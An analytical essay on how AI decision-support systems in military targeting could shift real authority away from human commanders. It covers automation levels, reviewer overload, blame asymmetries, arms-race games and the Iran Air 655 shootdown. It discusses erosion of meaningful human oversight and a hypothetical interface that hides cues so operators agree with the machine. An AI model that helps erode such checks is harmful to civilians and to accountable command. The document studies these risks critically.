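# Gradual automation of military command through decision support

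## Who decides in a military command, and what decision support does

A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses information and recommends options, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the early ones as running on decision trees that experts built by hand; developers now train many of them on large volumes of data instead. The software has also moved closer to the use of force. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) cites reported uses in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) adds the recent American operations in Iran.

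Some people who study these systems fear a gradual loss of human command that no government ever decides on. The software ranks the threats, proposes the targets and sets the pace, while an officer still signs the approval. The end point would be de facto delegation, in which the machine's output settles the decision although a human formally makes it. Others expect the software to help its users. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, argue that well-chosen systems could make military planning faster and less laborious without losing quality or human judgment. Judging between these views requires knowing who decides what in a command, and at which point the software is used.

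### One strike through the targeting cycle

In military usage, targeting means the whole process of choosing what to attack and how, and the attack itself is a short, late part of it. American doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides this targeting cycle into six phases, which can overlap or run backwards. An imaginary case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrates the cycle. In it, intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby residents all point to military activity at one site.

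The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, makes the first decision before any of these reports. The commander sets the objectives, the priorities among targets, the criteria for identifying targets and the actions that forces may take against them.

An intelligence analyst then interprets the reports. If the vehicles look like a military unit, the analyst opens a file on the site and develops it until it meets the standard for a candidate target. If the risk of misidentifying the site is high, the commander can ask outside intelligence agencies to vet the file. This step is optional because the agencies could not vet every target, and their answer does not bind the commander. A board then validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The staff judge advocate, the command's lawyer, advises on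 all of these steps. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list. If the site passes validation, a subordinate commander can put it forward as a nomination, which is a proposed target awaiting human approval. The joint force commander approves a ranked list of nominations for a set period.

Targeting officers match the site with a weapon and estimate the harm to people and buildings around it. Under the doctrine, the decision to strike must not rest solely on "a mechanistic or numeric process" where civilians may suffer. If the estimate is above a set limit, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides. Below that limit, the commander approves, changes or refuses the plan. Once a plan is approved, a unit receives its orders. The crew and their controllers must still confirm the target's identity and position before they fire. Afterwards, analysts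 assess the damage and may recommend a second attack, which takes the staff back to an earlier phase.

This process is slow in air operations, where Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the standard planning cycle takes 72 hours and the target list closes 36 hours before the aircraft fly. In the imaginary case, the vehicles prepare to leave, so the staff switch to dynamic targeting, a faster procedure for targets that may be gone before the standard cycle ends. The legal requirements stay the same, though the file may hold less detail. Only forces already on station can reach the site in time, and their munition has a larger blast radius. The targeting officer, the commander and the lawyer must now weigh the chance of the vehicles escaping against a greater danger to civilians. The decision timeline, the time between the first sign of a target and the last moment a decision can matter, has shrunk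 from days to the time the drivers need to leave.

Commanders never did most targeting work themselves. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners and estimated that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 percent of it. According to Ekelhof, target selection has several phases and begins before the targeting cycle, when political leaders approve broad sets of targets. A commander who approves a nominated target has therefore always relied on other people's choices. The number of people involved is part of the safeguard in the older arrangement, because an analyst, a validation board, a lawyer and a targeting officer each get a chance to notice that the concealed vehicles belong to a bus company.

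### What the software does at each step

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI-based decision support system by six functions, all of which appear in the example. The system *ingests* the intercepts, images and posts and links them in one store of knowledge. It uses that store to *generate* what each user needs. The analyst gets a ranked list of sites with confidence levels and an estimate of civilian harm, and the targeting officer gets a set of strike options. The system *enables* users to build their own displays and rearrange the order of work, for instance to run two checks at the same time instead of one after the other. Once a decision is made, it *automates* the steps that carry it out. The Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, transfers target data and fire orders to artillery units "upon human approval". A decision support system also *shares* the common picture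 with other headquarters and allies, leaving out what they are not allowed to see. It *interfaces* with older military systems, such as the one that controls artillery fire, so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

Much of decision support is clerical, but improving it matters for civilians too. Staff who plan air operations have kept their target lists largely in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an outdated copy may still send an aircraft to it. A single shared database prevents that kind of error.

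Generating targets is different because the software affects which sites people look at. Wood and colleagues separate systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and warn that criticism of one kind does not automatically apply to the other. Researchers disagree about how much the second kind can do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine software that pairs aircraft with munitions, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that it could do this reliably in air planning and would leave the task to experienced officers. Blanchard and Bruun mention a less cautious American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a target.

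Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun identify two differences between autonomous weapons and decision support. Autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase of the cycle, whereas decision support can be used in almost any phase. A mistake by an autonomous weapon also leads directly to harm unless something stops the attack, while a mistaken recommendation harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. The whole case for treating decision support as the safer technology depends on that person.

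The same machine can be either kind of system, depending on its setting. The American Patriot air defense system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the target it has selected.

### The loop, and a finer scale

Military writers usually describe such settings by the human's role. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until they approve each action, and *on the loop* if they watch the system act and can stop it. Being on the loop is a form of supervisory control, in which people monitor an automated process instead of doing the task themselves. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene. Patriot's operator is in the loop in manual mode, and on the loop in automatic mode as long as they watch the system and have time to stop it.

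All three terms describe the last step, from decision to action, and leave out everything that happened to the file before it reached the person who approves it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a more detailed description. It divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

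The scale for choosing and acting has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it presents all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, which keeps the human "in the loop". At level 6 the human is "on the loop", and the computer acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and tells the human afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

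The strike on the vehicles looks like this on the four-part scale, if a force automates as much as it can while keeping the approval:

| Function | Task in the example | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting intercepts, images and posts | Software, from sensors and data feeds |
| Analysing information | Recognising the vehicles, estimating how many civilians are near | Software |
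| Choosing an action | Ranking the site first, pairing an aircraft with a munition | Software, which puts forward one option |
| Carrying it out | Issuing the order and releasing the weapon | Software sends the order after a human approves; a crew attacks |

The first three functions are almost wholly automatic, yet the force can still truthfully report a human in the loop. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post that also praised AI tools for reducing work that took hours or days to seconds. His sentence would be true both of this force and of one whose staff did everything by hand, so it doesn't show how much of the work is automated.

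The table shows an outer limit, and few forces are likely to be near it. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the seamless connection of any sensor with any decision-maker and any weapon as more a vision than an operational reality. Heavy automation of the first two functions also does not necessarily weaken the control of the person at the end of the process. Ekelhof thought that better awareness of the situation might increase human control, but that careless use could bring an unacceptable loss of it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways are more pessimistic because, they argue, the system has already structured the choice "before the human enters it". Either account could apply to a command with the same approval steps.

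### Four tests for de facto delegation

In principle, an army could test whether a decision-support system is helping people decide or in effect making the decisions by removing the human approval and checking whether the same sites are attacked in the same order. If almost nothing changes, the approval was a formality. No army will run that experiment in a war, but armies could record four things that would provide close to the same evidence.

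The most obvious measure is how often people reject the system's recommendations, but the rate alone can mislead. Suppose that 10 of every 100 recommendations are mistaken. An officer who rejects ten at random will stop one mistake on average, while an officer who examines each file and also rejects ten may stop eight. A rate near zero is harmless if the system hardly ever errs. The better test is whether people reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. If they do not, the likely cause is automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

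A reviewer needs time and independent information to reject a nomination. A reviewer with 60 nominations in a ten-hour shift has ten minutes for each, and one with 600 has one minute. Faster software can raise or lower this figure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that staff could spend the hours they save on reviewing plans and exploring alternatives, but they also expect pressure from above to cut both time and staff. Independent information is harder to measure. An officer who confirms a nomination by looking at an image that the same system selected and labelled has not checked it against an independent source. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that staff will make fewer checks of their own once they believe that the system "already cross-checks everything".

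A third fact is whether the command could still do the work if the system failed. Officers who have stopped building target files by hand may lose the skill to spot errors in them, and a headquarters that has given up the posts cannot quickly get the people back. This is the weakest of the four facts as evidence of delegation, since an air force also depends on radar without delegating command to it. It matters mainly in combination with the others. A commander who distrusts the system but has no other way to produce targets can reject its advice only by not fighting.

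Last, someone has to set the cut-off for a ranked list, perhaps a confidence level below which the software does not display a site. A lower cut-off gives more targets and usually more mistakes. Blanchard and Bruun observe that developers may settle such matters, including the general types of target, long before anyone deploys the system. The people who approve nominations cannot correct these choices by rejecting more nominations, because they never see what the software left out. Doctrine already gives the commander the task of setting the criteria for identifying targets. A commander who chooses the cut-off, and knows how many errors to expect at that level, has exercised real authority in advance, even if the later approvals are quick. If the cut-off is a contractor's default that nobody in the headquarters has examined, part of the decision to use force has passed to people outside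 the chain of command.

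## How authority could shift without anyone transferring it

By choosing a default setting, a contractor can end up making part of a headquarters' decision without anyone ordering the change. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a similar shift in companies, using an economic model. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, a subordinate proposes projects to a superior, who can always overrule a proposal but must spend effort to find out whether it is good. A superior who hasn't found out does best to approve it, since an alternative picked blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although no rule has changed.

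Let B be the value to the superior of the best project, e the chance that the subordinate is well informed, and α the share of B that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. An informed superior gets B, while an uninformed one approves whatever the subordinate proposes and gets αeB on average, so becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B. If α is 0.8, that is 0.6B when the subordinate is well informed half the time, but only 0.24B when the subordinate is well informed 95 percent of the time. The superior therefore has less reason to check a better-informed subordinate. Superiors in the model also check each proposal less when they have more subordinates to watch or less time before the opportunity passes.

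If a targeting system takes the subordinate's place, better software, more nominations and shorter deadlines all push the commander towards approving nominations without reading them. The analogy is imperfect because much of the model concerns how to motivate subordinates, and software doesn't need motivation. Aghion and Tirole also don't treat approval without review as a mistake, since a superior with an excellent subordinate may be right to save the effort. But the model explains how control can shift while everyone follows the rules, and at least six mechanisms could shift it in a military command.

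### The options on the screen

A command receives more reports than its staff can read, so software sorts them, ranks the possible actions and displays the top few. The commander compares only those and chooses freely among them, but the software has already made most of the decision by selecting them. Suppose the screen shows three ways of bombing the concealed vehicles from the earlier example, each with a different munition. The list omits the option of following the vehicles until they are clear of the houses, and a tired commander may never think of it.

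*Who Holds the Reins?*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes this as control over choice architecture, the number and variety of choices a person sees. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) connects it with a habit described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which people build a story from the information in front of them and treat the rest as if it did not exist. Anchoring adds to the effect, according to *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025). If the system first estimates five civilian deaths, a commander's own estimate will tend to stay near five even after new reports arrive.

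An outside supplier may also shape the software's list of options, which is why *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that having a human in the loop is not enough for a state to keep control. These effects all depend on the commander having no other source of ideas. Assigning a staff officer to propose one course of action without the software would weaken them considerably.

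### More nominations than the reviewers can read

When people wrote every target file by hand, production and review grew together because both took staff hours. Software lets production grow without a matching increase in review. Amoroso and colleagues cite press investigations in which Israeli sources said that output in Gaza went "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day".

Suppose, as a stylised case, that twenty reviewers work 12-hour shifts, giving them 14,400 working minutes a day between them. They can spend 48 minutes on each nomination if there are 300 a day, but only 14.4 minutes if there are 1,000. Suppose also that 2 percent of nominations are wrong, and that the reviewers catch 90 percent of the wrong ones at the slower pace but only 50 percent at the faster. The number of wrong nominations they miss each day then rises from an average of 0.6 out of 6 to an average of 10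 out of 20.

Most of that rise comes from the assumed fall in the catch rate rather than from the added volume. If the reviewers still caught 90 percent of errors, 2 a day would get through, so the fall accounts for 8 of the 9.4 extra errors. A force would have to measure that fall for itself. The number of reviewers is also an assumption, since 67 people could give all 1,000 nominations the full 48 minutes. The constant error rate is another assumption. The 700 extra nominations come from further down the ranked list and may well be weaker, which would raise the error rate, while better software would lower it. To hold the daily figure at 0.6 with reviewers who catch only half the errors, the software's error rate would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.12 percent.

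The reviewers could also divide their time unequally. Suppose they spend 48 minutes on each of the 200 most doubtful files and 6 minutes on each of the others. If those 200 files contain 15 of the 20 errors, and the reviewers catch 90 percent of those 15 but only 30 percent of the other 5, then 5 errors get through instead of 10. This works only if the reviewers know in advance which files are doubtful, and the confidence scores they would use come from the same software.

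Sorting cannot keep human checks effective at every speed. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that the United States aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If that pace continued around the clock, the same twenty people would have 36 seconds to check each target.

### When refusal needs a reason

A reviewer with 14 minutes per file soon notices that approving takes one click, while refusing requires a written explanation. If the explanation takes ten minutes, it uses up most of the time for the next file. Refusing also carries more risk of blame. Amoroso and colleagues, quoting Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, point out that an officer who overrides the system "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong", whereas an officer who lets a bad recommendation through can blame the AI.

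Suppose an officer reviewing a nominated target cares only about avoiding blame, and a wrong refusal brings R units of blame while a wrong approval brings A. Refusing is safer only if the officer thinks the chance that the target is wrong is above R/(R + A). If both errors bring equal blame, the threshold is 50 percent. If a wrong refusal brings four times as much blame as a wrong approval, the threshold is 80 percent, and the officer will approve a target that has a 70 percent chance of being wrong. Few officers are that cynical, but superiors can unintentionally raise R by counting approved targets as output. One of the Israeli sources complained about that measure.

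Testing can also lead developers to design a screen that makes it easier for operators to agree with the machine. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, imagines a system that identifies targets more accurately than people do. Testers keep distrusting it when a genuine target stands beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the distracting detail from the screen, so testers accept the correct answer more often and measured accuracy improves. But if the object is one day a real school bus, the operator may no longer see the detail that would have raised a doubt.

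### Racing a faster opponent

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish natural shortages of time from those that people create. A nuclear missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch, and the defender cannot extend that time. A reviewer in a targeting office, by contrast, is short of time because superiors want the staff to keep up with the machine. Software may not relieve even the natural shortage, because officers have to verify its warnings. If it recognises a launch three minutes sooner than the older sensors did but its warning takes four minutes longer to check, officers have one minute less to decide.

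Competition blurs the distinction between a pace an army chooses and one imposed on it. Each army sets its own pace, but its opponent has to treat that pace as fixed, like a missile's flight time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how tools introduced as advisers create pressure to delegate more, because commanders struggle to keep up. A simple game shows when that pressure should lead to more delegation.

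Two rival armies each decide whether to keep a human check or drop it. If both keep it, each scores 0. An army that drops the check while its rival keeps it gains 3 from being faster, and the slower rival loses 5. If both drop it, neither is faster. An army without the check also loses M from mistakes that a person would have caught.

| Cost of mistakes (M) | Score if the rival keeps the check | Score if the rival drops the check | Best reply |
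|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keep 0, drop +1 | Keep −5, drop −2 | Drop, whatever the rival does |
| 4 | Keep 0, drop −1 | Keep −5, drop −4 | Do what the rival does |
| 6 | Keep 0, drop −3 | Keep −5, drop −6 | Keep, whatever the rival does |

When M is 2, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both armies drop the check and score −2 although both would prefer 0. When M is 4, it is a Stag Hunt, in which both armies keep the check if they trust each other and drop it if they don't. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of language models on such games, classifies capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. A human check could be either, depending on how damaging mistakes are.

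Dropping the check is the best reply to a careful rival only if the gain from speed exceeds M, and to a careless rival only if the loss from slowness exceeds M. An army loses less from slowness if its forces can survive a first strike and retaliate. In a slow crisis, a few minutes of checking make little difference to either side. If the gain and the loss both fall to 1, keeping the check is the best reply even in the top row of the table. The cost of mistakes is probably highest for nuclear launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that several states have given assurances that seem to be against delegating the launch decision to AI.

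Some models of an AI race reach a gloomier result because they leave out M. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a state that pauses alone must become less secure, because there is no term for the state's own errors. The paper justifies this by treating defeat as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a future one. That may be how governments think, but it does not show that they are right. *To regulate or not* (2019) does account for such errors. In its model, careful developers pay more and move more slowly, while reckless ones may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. The disaster harms only the reckless developer, whereas in war much of the harm falls on civilians, so a commander may set M too low.

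An army's beliefs about its rival matter most in the middle row, where M is 4. The army should keep the check if it thinks there is less than a one-half chance that its rival has dropped its own, and drop it if the chance is higher. No government can easily see whether a foreign officer reads a file before approving it, so the estimate rests on speeches, exercises and sales pitches. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns against acting on threats that are only perceived and that the sellers of these tools may have exaggerated. Two armies could each abandon a check that both wanted to keep, because each wrongly believed the other had already done so.

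This gives governments a selfish reason to care about their enemies' procedures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each nation might insist that its adversaries keep human control. This is consistent with the table, where an army always scores higher when its rival keeps the check. Human control is hard to verify, because an inspector can count missiles more easily than measure how long someone spends reviewing a decision.

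### Losing the manual method

As officers lose the skill to do the work by hand, the software looks better by comparison, and the command has less reason to pay for the posts and training that manual work requires. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that this can lead to dependency. Dorsey adds that commanders who can no longer assess a strike themselves will also learn less from it that they can apply to the next one.

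The model of formal and real authority suggests that the process is self-reinforcing. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to keep control of the matters they know best from experience. A commander who loses that experience has to work harder on each check, so he or she makes fewer checks and loses more experience.

Plans come to depend on the output too. A force that has gone from 50 targets a year to 100 a day could return to its old method only by giving up more than 99 percent of its targets. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* argues more generally that the way armed forces build such technology into their work can lock it in and make turning back hard to imagine.

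Loss of skill is the easiest of these mechanisms to prevent, though preventing it takes time and staff. A headquarters can hold regular exercises with the system switched off and keep the posts it needs for them. Designers could also build systems that improve their users' skills. The legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that decision support should do this in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), and mentions research on systems that help people manage their emotions while deciding.

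### Practice becomes the standard

A rule requiring a real human check might stop this, but practice can change how people interpret the rule. Ingvild Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, defines a social norm as a shared understanding of what is appropriate. Such understandings can come from treaties and public debate, but also from people doing the same thing so often that it seems normal. Bode had developed the idea with Hendrik Huelss in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), which argues that procedural standards emerging from the development and use of autonomous weapons often contradict more fundamental norms.

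Air defense is the main example of a low standard for human control spreading without anyone proposing it. According to *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025), designers began automating in the 1960s because crews reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. The operators became supervisors, with little to do until they suddenly had seconds to decide. At least 89 states now operate air defense systems, and by buying and using them they have treated the operators' reduced role as acceptable. When diplomats took up autonomous weapons in the 2010s, they mostly ignored these systems, spoke of autonomy as a future problem, or held up the existing systems as models of human control.

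Target review could change in the same way. If a unit spends 14 minutes per file during a busy month and no scandal follows, planners may take 14 minutes as the baseline for the next operation. The law is vulnerable to this drift because its standards depend on what a reasonable commander would do and which precautions are feasible. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that machine speed will change how both are judged. Bode thinks states may come to interpret the core rules of war differently, or the rules may stay the same but matter less.

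The theory is hard to test because silence is ambiguous. A navy's use of an automatic gun against missiles shows that it accepts a few seconds of human control there, but not that it would accept a few seconds before bombing a house. States have also openly supported an opposing norm, saying in United Nations talks that humans must remain in control of the use of force. Bode's account would gain support if officials began to defend brief target reviews by pointing to air defense, or if successive manuals treated shorter and shorter reviews as adequate.

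### The case for relying on the software

Defenders of decision support can accept much of this and still conclude that command consists of setting objectives, priorities and limits. Ekelhof found that commanders depended on staffs to filter what they saw long before the software arrived. E-International Relations describes how American Army and Marine Corps planners already list in advance the moments when a commander will have to decide, with courses of action for each, in what is essentially a spreadsheet. A commander who insisted on studying everything would be overloaded and would know less about each decision. Even Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants, fits this description of command in one respect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that its use reflected confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

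Software may also find signs of civilians that a staff would miss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application whose AI tools can scan unstructured data for such signs, a job too large to do by hand at the speed of the targeting cycle. Dorsey, a critic, accepts that such tools can in some cases help to protect civilians. The tools can also leave better records than a staff does. A log can show which options the system displayed, which version was running and how long the reviewer looked, while no comparable record exists of an analyst's thinking during the preparation of a slide. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* says a state must retain control over such logs.

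Davidovic goes further and questions whether having a person check a weapon's decisions makes it safer. That is an empirical question, and the answer may be no against very fast attacks or with hundreds of drones sharing information. Suppose a ship's system issues 1,000 warnings, 20 of them false, and an operator rejects half of the false ones but also 5 percent of the genuine ones. The operator would prevent 10 mistaken shots but let 49 real threats through.

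That argument is strong for a ship under missile attack but much weaker for a list of buildings to bomb, because an officer who wrongly refuses to bomb a warehouse has usually lost a day. The staff can nominate it again with better evidence. Even a human check that did nothing for accuracy might serve other purposes. Bode lists several that have come up in the international debate, including keeping someone accountable, slowing decisions down and protecting human dignity.

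Like software, a human staff filters what the commander sees, but twenty analysts can't produce 1,000 files a day, so their commander never has to approve that many. Analysts also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a single system can repeat the same mistake in every similar file. Such a fault does more harm until someone finds it, but is then easier to correct. The time that software saves can go to reviewing each nomination or to handling more of them. If the twenty reviewers had stayed at 300 nominations a day and the software had taken over their clerical work, they would have had more than 48 minutes for each. They run short of time in the stylised case because the volume was deliberately raised, a decision a commander could reverse.

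### Evidence that would decide between them

An army could settle part of the dispute by slipping files it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch at different daily volumes. If reviewers catch the same share at 1,000 files a day as at 300, the fear about volume is misplaced. If they catch a much smaller share at 1,000, they are not using the freed time for judgment. The army could test Davidovic's claim by comparing the software's recommendations with the reviewers' final decisions in old cases where the truth is now known. Both tests also need a comparison with the manual method, because critics of decision support too easily measure it against a staff that never errs.

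A refusal rate is also unreliable on its own. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates stop proposing what they expect their superiors to reject. Retraining a system on past refusals will have the same effect, so a falling refusal rate may mean that commanders have taught the system what they want. The logs could be used to check whether refusals had changed later recommendations.

Review times for targets that cannot move would test the argument that competition forces quick decisions. A faster opponent can explain why a crew has only seconds to decide about an incoming missile, but not why a building that will still be there next week is reviewed for only a few seconds.

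## Aegis and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

Armed forces automated air defense early because its crews are short of time. Before computers, operators read contacts off a radar screen and colleagues marked them on a plotting board. An aircraft flying at 600 knots covers ten nautical miles in a minute, so a mark one minute old is off by that distance. The Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat* describes how the fast aircraft and missiles of the 1950s left American warships with a "tidal wave of information" to process.

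The first large computer network built to support military command was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which defended cities and linked 23 sites in the United States and Canada. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed it for the US Air Force, traces it to the discovery in 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. SAGE's computers took over combining radar and weather reports, which came from too many places for people to merge by hand in time. Operators still identified aircraft, and the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* shows the console where they pointed a light gun at an aircraft on the screen to give it an identification number. By the time SAGE became fully operational in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat.

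The Navy wanted similar help aboard a single ship. Boslaugh, in *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, describes experiments in the early 1950s with a crude computer that stored radar readings, joined them into tracks (running records of each moving object) and worked out courses for interceptors. These jobs suited a machine because each required new arithmetic whenever a target moved. The Naval Tactical Data System went to sea in the early 1960s, and some captains hated it. In 1962, as Boslaugh recalls in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, officers due to command new missile frigates told the project office that no computer would fire their missiles and they would go to sea with the system switched off.

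### How Aegis sorts aircraft

By 1988 the Navy had a few ships whose computers could fire missiles. The Aegis system on these ships connects a long-range radar to computers that track objects and guide weapons. It gives each detected object a track number and updates its position, course, speed and altitude. It also sends a radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Military aircraft can answer in Mode II, while both airliners and military aircraft can answer in Mode III.

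An operator who selects a track sees these details as text on a small screen at the console. The captain and the senior officers also have four large screens that show the tracks as symbols on a map. In 1988 the large screens could not show an aircraft's altitude as it changed.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, set out how much of the remaining work a crew can hand over:

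| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track's details | Judges what the track is and whether to fire |
| IFF, identification and drop-track rules | Queries aircraft in a set area, labels tracks as friend, unknown or hostile, and removes false ones such as weather | Judges whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Fires by hand |
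| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

In the last setting, the crew is on the loop. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy has trained crews to rely on their own judgment over the automatic settings, unlike the Army with the similar Patriot system.

Every setting except the first depends on criteria that people write beforehand, which the Navy calls doctrine. A captain can decide in harbor which combinations of speed, altitude and course count as a threat, and the computer can then apply those criteria in seconds. This lets people make the judgment while they still have time to think. The weakness is that they have to anticipate the situations in which the computer will apply the criteria.

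The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, lists rules that the cruiser USS Vincennes had in force on the day it shot down Flight 655. Under one rule, the computer labeled an unknown track as an assumed enemy if it was above 55,000 feet and moving at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Ordinary airliners don't fly that high or that fast, so the rule was unlikely to apply to one.

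The Vincennes's superiors in the American task force in the Persian Gulf set a much broader rule, ordering ships to identify every track that began in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Ten civilian flights were due to leave Iran's Bandar Abbas airport that Sunday, and each would start with that label. The Iranian air force also used the airport, which explains the caution, but giving every departure the same label did not help crews tell them apart. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, undertook to correct the order after the accident.

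The rules of engagement were another judgment made in advance. They required positive identification before a ship fired on an aircraft, except when the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before, and the standing orders also stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

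The Vincennes was already fighting when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had fired on its helicopter that morning, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats. The crew also expected trouble from the air. Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend.

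Fogarty's team reconstructed the next minutes from testimony and the ship's data tapes. The ranges and altitudes below are those the system recorded or those that matched its record at the time.

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The Vincennes sends its first radio warning |
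| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells the task force that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; the task force commander agrees but wants a warning first |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Captain Will Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, the captain's team hears that the aircraft is descending |
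| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 | Five seconds into the minute, Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | Two missiles hit the aircraft |

The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. It had climbed steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sent the civilian code 6760 throughout. President Reagan said in a statement the same day (Reagan Library, 1988) that the ship had "followed standing orders".

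A crew member looked for the flight in the airline schedule but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the darkness of the combat information center, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's departure 27 minutes behind schedule.

The report of an F-14 came from the IFF equipment. An operator querying an aircraft from a separate control box had to set the distance from which the box accepted replies. The operator selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the distance setting stayed at the airport until somebody changed it by hand. Unusual air conditions were carrying signals a long way that morning, so the box probably picked up Mode II-1100, a code the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, from a military aircraft parked at Bandar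 Abbas.

The ship's main computer never attached that code to the airliner. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. By then the word "F-14" had gone out over the internal voice circuit, and an operator had typed it beside the track on the large screen. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

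The reported descent is harder to explain. The coordinator called out a falling altitude whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Three others in the room agreed with him, although the tapes show the aircraft climbing continuously. The investigators suggested that he might have read out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers himself. The range was falling from 15 miles to 10 at the time, so someone who mistook miles for thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was descending from 15,000 feet to 10,000.

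They also consulted Navy medical staff, who proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit the story they already believe. Memory errors distorted the evidence further. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, but it was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell.

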